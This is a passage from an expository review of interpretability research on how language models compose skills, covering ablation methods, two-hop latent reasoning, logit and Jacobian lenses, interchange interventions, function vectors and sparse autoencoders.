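Setting a component to zero may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Later layers can then fail because their input is unusual, even if the missing information was irrelevant. Replacing the activation with an average is usually less disruptive. Han and colleagues went further by using values from a real alternative input, but these also add information about a different question. The table compares the three methods on Qwen2.5-32B, giving the loss on tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

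| Domain of the ablated neurons | Alternative values | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within a domain than outside it. But most of the damage in the main experiment came from giving the model misleading information. When the researchers only removed the neurons' information, formal tasks lost 6 to 8 points instead of 33. The selected neurons help determine which answer the model gives, but it can usually do the tasks without them.

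Li and Subramani found less difference between methods. When they replaced activations with their averages over altered inputs from the tested task, the specificity gaps for neurons rose to 36.1 points under EAP-IG and 30.7 under RelP. The gaps for heads and MLP blocks stayed small, at 1.6 and 6.9 points. These averages preserve whatever is constant across a task, such as its template, so damage to the model's ability to process the prompt can't be the only reason the coarse circuits lack specificity.

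### When attribution methods disagree

EAP-IG and RelP often produce circuits with different components for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected a circuit's components more than the choice of task did, and a researcher who used a different method for each task could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between skills.

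Direct ablation doesn't remove the disagreement over which heads matter. Bair and colleagues compared the five heads their method ranked most important for GSM8K with the top five from a search that removed every head individually. On average, their method found a third of the search's top five with 100 tests and about half with 300. The two heads that accounted for most of the effect were easier to recover than the rest, so the two methods disagreed more about the less important heads.

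Some conclusions stay the same even when different methods or models give different lists of components. The neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.16, yet both sets were specific to their tasks. Xu found that a different type of head was most important for IOI in each of three models, but Han and colleagues found that the pattern of which tasks share neurons was similar across all six models they tested.

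## Finding and moving the intermediate result

Transfer and ablation reveal a skill's parts only through changes in performance, but researchers can also look for the intermediate result directly. If a network answers the question about *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* in two steps, some of its activations should represent "John Boyne" before any represent 1971. Replacing the representation of Boyne with that of another author should then change the year the network gives.

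### The compositionality gap

Questions of the form g(f(x)) are two-hop questions, and a model can know both hops without being able to combine them. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the whole correct) / (questions with both hops correct)

If a model correctly answers who wrote each of 100 books and when each writer was born, but gives the right birth year for only 40 of the books from the title alone, the gap is 60%.

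Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 two-hop tasks, most of them about facts, translation or arithmetic. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, without stating the rule. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the questions whose hops it answered correctly when asked separately, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, they also compared larger and smaller models, and models with and without written reasoning.

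| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning | 49% → 18% |

Each increase in size helped less than the one before. Some of the failures may come from misreading the task, because the gap narrowed faster with size when the prompt included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2."

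Newer models can answer some of these questions without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. One two-hop question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died.

The source of the facts also matters. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), every model combined two facts 100% of the time when the prompt supplied them, but only 37% to 64% of the time from memory. This may be because attention heads in many layers can fetch a fact from the prompt, whereas recalling a stored fact depends on particular layers. But in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about three people's birth years, even though the prompt stated everything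 they needed.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without using the year or the Olympics. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by training models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Those successes are good evidence of two-step computation, since no training text could have contained the answer.

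### Reading the layers with the logit lens

At the end of a transformer, a fixed matrix W (the unembedding matrix) converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the residual stream h at some intermediate layer:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W. This gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer. If "authentic" is near the top in the middle layers and "auténtico" is at the top in the last layer, the model probably found the English word first and then translated it.

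Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each trace by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/50 for fiftieth. For each question, they took the intermediate result's highest score at any layer. They included only questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly, both as separate hops and as a whole. Twelve of the 18 tasks had enough such questions.

The two kinds of processing were clearest in a pair of tasks:

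- In the antonym task, the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, as in bogus → authentic → auténtico. The English antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers, before the Spanish word.
- In the film task, it had to give the year in which a film's director was born, as in *Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942. The year appeared without any readable trace of the director.

Nearly identical tasks could also differ in whether the intermediate result was readable. When the model added a number and then doubled the sum, this depended on whether it added 10 or 100.

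Khandelwal and Pavlick describe the scores as bimodal because 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other models, the figure was between 77% and 85%. This is weaker evidence for two distinct mechanisms than it seems. A score below 0.1 means the intermediate result never ranked higher than 11th, and a score of at least 0.5 means it reached first or second. The scores in between cover only ranks 3 to 10, in a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. If the ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clusters, about 88% of them would still fall outside that range. The contrast between tasks is more convincing, since nearly every antonym example showed the intermediate word and almost no film example showed the director.

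To explain the contrast, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at the model's embeddings, which are the starting values it gives each input token. They tested whether adding one fixed vector t could take every input in a task to its answer:

u(answer) ≈ e(input) + t

Here e(input) is the average embedding of the input's tokens, and u(answer) is the row of W for the answer's first token. They fitted t on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better this single shift worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result. How well the shift worked accounted for 65% of the variation in the trace's strength between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average r² across other models was 0.66. A model may therefore compute an answer directly when a simple shift leads from input to answer, and in two steps otherwise.

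The correlation is based on only twelve tasks, three of which are the antonym task with different target languages. The measure of fit may also favour some tasks for an unrelated reason. For example, birth years resemble one another, so one shift could be close to all of them without identifying the right year.

### What a lens can miss

The logit lens can miss the director even when the model represents it. The lens assumes that intermediate layers encode words the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that this assumption can fail badly. On models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the logit lens did not produce plausible predictions. The tuned lens instead learns a separate conversion for each layer. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can show the final answer early instead of the intermediate result.

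In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers describe this fault and propose the Jacobian lens as an alternative. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J that converts the layer's activations into the final layer's format:

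scores = W · norm(J · h)

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also reveals readable content in earlier layers.

Both lenses test for single tokens, which makes names harder to detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick had to represent each intermediate result by its first token, but a model could represent Scorsese as a particular person without being close to producing the word "Martin". An English antonym is usually much easier to identify from one token, so some of the difference between the antonym and film tasks might come from the lenses.

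They repeated the analysis with a patchscope, which inserts an activation into a new prompt designed to make the model output the token that the activation represents. The pattern was broadly similar, but the strength of the correlation with embedding geometry depended on the tool, falling to r² = 0.30 with the patchscope. They suggest that the logit lens may be better at detecting these intermediate results.

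### Results that a model represents but does not use

A readable intermediate result may also have no effect on the model's output. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and used the Jacobian lens to find the direction for "Spanish". They replaced it with the direction for "French" while the model read the question. When the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about as easy to read from the activations in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

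In several of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the intermediate result was clearly readable even on questions that the model got wrong. Across tasks, its presence was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). To find out whether a model uses an intermediate result, a researcher has to change it and see how the answer changes.

### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, a donor and a target, and copies part of the donor's activations into the target run. If those activations carry the intermediate result, the target's answer should change in a way the researcher can predict.

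Suppose the target prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and the donor prompt is "the largest city in the state containing Oakland". Without intervention, the model answers Austin to the target prompt and Los Angeles to the donor prompt. The researcher then replaces the activations that seem to represent Texas in the target run with those that seem to represent California in the donor run.

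| What the copied activations carry | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The state, which later steps use | Sacramento |
| The donor's final answer | Los Angeles |
| Nothing that the target run uses | Austin |

Sacramento answers neither original question, so the model can reach it only by applying the target's second step to the donor's intermediate result. The donor question must call for something other than a capital. Otherwise, Sacramento would also be the donor's final answer, and the first two rows would contain the same prediction.

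Khandelwal and Pavlick used this design for their causal check. For example, the donor might turn "philosophical" into the German "praktisch" through the intermediate "practical", while the target turns "bogus" into the Spanish "auténtico". If the copied activations carry "practical", the target's output should move towards the Spanish "práctico".

In the antonym tasks, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score for the predicted new answer rose by 0.20. The rise is evidence that the model uses the antonym as a step. But the score for the donor's own answer also rose, by 0.24, so the copied activations also carried either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. The effects were smaller on questions about companies, though they were larger where the lens had found a clear intermediate result. In the arithmetic tasks, the intervention mainly raised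 the score for the donor's own answer, so it may not have moved an intermediate number.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues made a more selective swap when they studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks that represents the blocks' computation with 30 million features, then traced which features influenced which others. The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas and another from the word "capital" to features that make the model name a capital. The two paths met at features for saying "Austin".

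They tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Their Oakland question also asked for a capital, so moving the state could in principle have moved the donor's answer too. This is less likely when only the features for California are moved than when all the activations are copied. The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

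*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides a larger test. In one prompt, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

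The researchers also checked whether the direction for "ant" already contained some "6". If it did, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the numbers directly. Instead, it took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number.

Another experiment in the same work shows that a small readable signal can matter. The researchers built a fuller representation of each intermediate result without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part held 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28% of prompts, and on 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

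### When the answer changes for another reason

A changed answer is weaker evidence of two-step computation when it differs from the answer that such computation predicts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used a chain that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run that asked only for the main character into a run that asked the two-hop question, and the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". The same thing happened in 26 of 32 chains across three small models, and never with random neurons.

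This shows that the neurons help determine whether the model gives the final answer or stops at the intermediate one. It doesn't show that a second step reads "Simba" from them, because Simba was also the donor's final answer. Part of the effect was disruption. When Yavuz copied the same neurons from an unrelated two-hop question, the model's preference for the correct answer over the intermediate one still fell by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model.

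The full group of 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 chains. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might mistake it for the place where the model stores the intermediate result.

Yavuz also found a case where interchange corrected a false impression from ablation. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer on capital-city questions by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activation whatever the country. The model needed that near-constant activation, but there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular capital.

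### One result used by several skills

A two-step computation is compositional only if another skill also uses one of its parts. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature, described earlier, when it predicts publication years in journal citations. They replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new year ends in 8, as does the sum of 9 and 9, so sums and citations share this part.

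A sum can also serve as an intermediate result. When the model completed "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 made "9" a more likely output but also fed into the multiplication. Other features responded to the form of the expression and favoured the multiplication over outputting 9.

In the same model, the operation of finding an antonym can be changed separately from the word it applies to. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model equivalent prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. The synonym swap worked only when the researchers made the new features about four times as active as they had been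 in the prompt they came from, so the model may not normally rely on these features so heavily.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies one swap to several skills. Exchanging the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

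The experiment shows that several skills use the same code for a country, but not that they read it from the same place. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this work, draws the stronger conclusion that the model uses one shared representation for all the questions. It argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have affected at most one copy. But the researchers made the swap at every token and over a range of layers, so it would also have changed separate copies that used the same direction.

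### Moving activations between formats

The same calculation can appear as a sum, a word problem or a line of code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for all three formats. They ranked the neurons for each format and kept those that ranked highly in every one. This is a form of circuit overlap, but they also tested what the shared neurons do.

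In Llama-3-8B, researchers replaced the activations of all neurons in the later layers, except the shared ones, with averages. With roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons left in each layer, the model kept nearly all of its signal for the correct answer in addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed the signal, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so these results apply only to the last stage of the calculation.

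Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. For example, Llama-3-8B answered 97% of multiplication problems correctly in code but 75% in symbols. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, at the last token before the answer. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

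They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The transplant alone doesn't establish this, because the two runs had the same correct answer. The copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a simple linear readout could recover the answer more than half the time. The transplant may therefore have copied over a finished answer in a form that both formats share. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats. Naganna and colleagues sorted the neurons by the arithmetic patterns they respond to, such as a range of results or a repeating digit. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of patterns in all three formats, although most had some in common.

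Components can be useful in two formats even when their activations differ between the formats. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose eight attention heads using only prompts made of repeated symbols. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on a task in ordinary English, where the model had to judge which of two claims had more supporting reports. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

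### Moving an operation from integers to letters

A researcher can rule out moving a finished answer by moving the difference between two operations instead. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to find the next or previous item in a list of 16, either the integers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. Both lists wrap around at the end.

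In one example, the source item is 3:

1. Ask the model for the integer before 3, and separately for the integer after it. The answers are 2 and 4.
2. Subtract the activations for "after" from those for "before". The difference should represent the change from one operation to the other.
3. Ask the model for the letter after i. It would normally answer "j".
4. Add the difference to the model's activations. If it carries the operation, the model should move towards "h", the letter before i.

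Shan always paired an integer with a letter whose position in the letter list was five places further along than the integer's position in the integer list, so 3 went with i, not d. Copying the integer answer, 2, would therefore push the model towards c instead of h. Each source item supplied its own difference, whereas a function vector is the same for every input.

To measure the effect, let M be the log-probability of "h" minus the log-probability of "j". The recovery is

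R = (M after the change − M for "after") / (M for "before" − M for "after")

A recovery of 1 means that the model favors "h" as strongly as it would on a prompt for the letter before i. The table gives the average over all 16 items, combining transfers in both directions between integers and letters.

| What Shan added or replaced | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The difference between the right two operations | 0.55 |
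| The difference between another pair of operations, scaled to the same length | 0.29 |
| Random directions of the same length (average of 32) | 0.03 |
| Nothing: a zero vector, or activations replaced with themselves | 0 |

The last row combines four no-op controls, which would have shown any effect of the software used to make the change. Disturbances of the same size in random directions had very little effect. The wrong-operation control is the most informative, because it recovered about half as much as the real difference. So only about 0.27 of the recovery was specific to the operation. Some of the rest may come from a general signal that the instruction has changed.

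Shan fixed the analysis and its 36 candidate transfers in advance. The candidates combined two ways of wording the prompts, three pairs of lists (the third list was four-digit binary numbers) and six ordered pairs of operations (one of the operations reverses the list). Five candidates passed on the first set of data and three on a second set, which Shan kept separate until the first analysis was complete. Only the transfer described here passed on both, with a p-value of 0.007 after correction for the number of candidates.

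One of the 36 transfers succeeded, but the other 35 did not all fail, because Shan tested a transfer only if the model could reliably perform both operations on both lists. On the second set of data, only six candidates met that standard. Two of the three that passed were the same transfer with different wording, which makes the result look less like a fluke. But the opposite change, from "before" to "after", did not pass on the second set with either wording. Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same estimates, but both versions used the same model and the same two layers.

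## Single directions that evoke a skill

Shan's method needs a separate vector for each item in a list, but on simpler tasks, one vector can make a model perform the task on any input. This is the best evidence for the atomic hypothesis, because if a network represents a skill as one feature, adding that feature's direction to the activations should make the network use the skill.

### One vector for a whole task

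A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses the examples into a single vector. They ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum", and saved the activation vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation vector with the saved one. The saved vector couldn't contain the answer for corn, because corn wasn't in the first prompt. Across 18 tasks, this method kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the model achieved with the examples in its prompt. Without examples or a saved vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

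The vector could also override the prompt. When the prompt's examples changed verbs to the past tense but the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from a few attention heads. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that show examples of task t, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head j ā_j(t).
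2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer reveal the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up the chosen heads' average outputs for the task: v(t) = Σ ā_j(t).

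The researchers added the sum v(t), called the function vector, to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. With no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours".

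*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive way to find the heads, using only one run per prompt and no shuffled prompts. It scores each head by how far its output differs from a prediction based on averages.

### Choosing a skill and carrying it out

Adding a function vector changes the activations by the same amount for every input. With the country-to-capital vector added, the model outputs "Paris" after "France" and "Tokyo" after "Japan", so the rest of the network must find each capital. Todd and colleagues therefore describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it.

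Antonyms show this most clearly. Suppose that adding a fixed vector t were enough to turn a word's representation e into that of its opposite. Then

e(cold) = e(hot) + t

e(hot) = e(cold) + t

If adding a fixed vector t turned every word into its opposite, then hot + t = cold and cold + t = hot. Together these give 2t = 0, so t would have to be zero and could not change any word. Yet adding GPT-J's antonym vector produced the right answer 48% of the time with no examples in the prompt, so later layers must do the remaining computation. Function vectors also had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, where little computation remains.

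We can therefore distinguish a selector, which determines which skill the network uses, from the machinery that carries the skill out. Two skills might have these parts:

- P(capital of a country) = {select capital, look up country}
- P(currency of a country) = {select currency, look up country}

The two skills have separate selectors but share a lookup, so they are compositional even though each can be evoked by its own single vector. Ablating a selector would damage only that selector's skill, so an ablation matrix built from selectors alone would match what the atomic hypothesis predicts.

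The search for function vectors is likely to find components that select a task and miss those that carry it out. The intact and shuffled prompts contain the same kinds of words and differ mainly in whether the examples reveal the task. The components that process the query are available in both, so restoring one head's output does not identify them. Comparisons of minimal pairs instead miss components that represent the task itself.

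Here too, whether skills share parts depends on the choice of unit. Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task in GPT-J, and only the heads' outputs differed, so the skills share heads but may have separate directions. The method selects heads by their average score over many tasks, which favours shared heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages over 37 tasks.

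Some function vectors may select only a type of answer. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-to-capital vector into words, the top ones were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built a new vector that matched only the original's preferences among its top 100 words. It still reached 58% accuracy on capitals, compared with the original's 83%. A general push towards capital cities, combined with the country in the prompt, may explain much of that accuracy. A similar push towards one type of answer can't explain the antonym vector, whose accuracy fell from 48% to 5% in the same test.

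### Two groups of heads that represent the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found direct evidence of selectors acting on machinery. They applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. Others, called retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". When they strengthened the output of the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads promoted the right answer, and each promoted it more strongly.

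One head can help select several skills, using a different direction for each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 produced words like "cities" when the task was to name a capital, and words like "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Activations from a related task did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks shared some heads.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples or an instruction. Function vectors depend more on which of the two the prompt gives. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the method for extracting function vectors to instructions and, according to Yang and colleagues, found mostly different heads from those used for examples.

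Yang and colleagues also compared the lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 20 heads that contributed most to function vectors across tasks. The two groups were largely disjoint, although both represent the task. Each group might be a complete selector for the same skill, the groups might work in sequence, or each might do part of the selecting. The comparison alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities, partly because lexical task heads are identified by their readable output and function vector heads by their causal effect.

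Lexical task heads are only part of the explanation. Activating them in a prompt without examples recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. They can also represent the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model output "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea could be read as either the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country, and prompts like this activated the heads for "country" more strongly.

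### The same task in a different format

If a skill's function vector were the network's only representation of that skill, the vector should be similar however the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven relations, including antonyms and plurals. They presented each relation in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

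Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If each vector is the sum of a part common to the format and a part specific to the relation, and all these parts are perpendicular, then a similarity of 0.90 between relations means that the common part makes up about 90% of the vector's squared length. The vectors still distinguished the relations within each format, so the small remainder can matter.

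The researchers then added vectors to prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation. One prompt ended with "salty". Without a vector, the model gave a 49% probability to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
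|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French tokens are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two words for sweet. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model start an answer such as "(a)". A function vector from one format therefore evokes both the skill and that format's way of answering.

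A concept vector is also a sum of head outputs, but Opiełka and colleagues chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, whatever the format. Depending on the model, between zero and four of the top 20 heads were also among the top 20 for function vectors. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors, but they had little effect unless the prompt already contained the task. They seem to strengthen a skill that the prompt has already evoked, whereas function vectors can evoke one themselves.

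These results are consistent with the earlier success of function vectors in new prompts. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other templates with different introductory text and separators between examples. With those templates and no examples, GPT-J's average accuracy was 40%. Switching from open questions to multiple choice also changes the form of the answer, so it is a harder test. The representation closest to a general concept of "antonym" is not the one that best evokes the skill, so it is difficult to identify either with the whole skill.

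### Adding vectors to combine tasks

Function vectors themselves may have parts. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task was to copy the first item (Italy), another to name its capital (Rome), and another to copy the last item (France). From these they calculated a vector for naming the last item's capital (Paris):

v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

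This should work if each vector is the sum of a position and an operation. The right-hand side is then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which simplifies to last + capital. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on seven tasks that involve the last item in a list.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Vector extracted from the task | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
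| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The calculated vector did better on capitals than both the extracted vector and giving the model ten examples, but it almost always failed on antonyms and translation. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when one vector selects a word and the other determines how to transform it, since different mechanisms may do these jobs. Adding an ordinary country-to-capital vector while the model reads the same lists would be a useful control. If the model tends to use the most recent country anyway, it could answer "Paris" without any representation of "last".

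*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) added a trained vector for antonyms to one for English-to-French translation, to make the model give the opposite of an English word in French. The sum performed competitively, but a new vector trained on ten examples of the combined task worked better. Yang and colleagues activated two groups of lexical task heads together on questions such as which city is the capital of the country containing a given park, and recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

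The sum of two skill vectors can't specify which skill to apply first, because v(A) + v(B) = v(B) + v(A). Order hardly matters for antonyms and translation, but it can matter in arithmetic. Starting from 5, adding ten and then doubling gives 30, while doubling and then adding ten gives 20. If a model can do both correctly, the information about order must come from something other than a plain sum of the two vectors.

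*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, inserting one is like giving the model a single blended example, which it still has to interpret and apply.

### Sparse autoencoders

Function vectors start from a task that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for features without being given any tasks. It takes a list of activations x and calculates

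f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f says how active each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary is. An entry is called a latent, and its column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few latents active:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty for active latents)

Leask and colleagues trained several sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. One autoencoder had 49,152 latents, of which about 42 were active on a typical token.

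Many latents respond to a single recognisable concept, which neurons often do not. Researchers therefore hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a network's true, indivisible features. In work on sparse autoencoders, "atomic" usually means indivisible in this sense. An indivisible latent could still serve many skills, so finding one would not show that any skill is atomic in the sense defined by P(s).

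The sparsity penalty favours combining features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, activates only "blue square". The larger dictionary gets a lower penalty, even though the network has no single feature for blue squares.

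### Dividing a latent into meta-latents

Leask and colleagues tested for this kind of combination with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on another one's dictionary:

1. They took the direction of each of the 49,152 latents as a list of 768 numbers.
2. They trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct these directions. It had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them for each latent.
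3. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each latent from the texts that activated it, and each meta-latent from the latents that used it.
4. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions.

GPT-4o-mini chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents for "Einstein" included scientists, famous people and Germany, as well as astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

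The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would account for only about 5% of another random direction. So latents share a lot of structure, but the decomposition misses almost half of the variation, which could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

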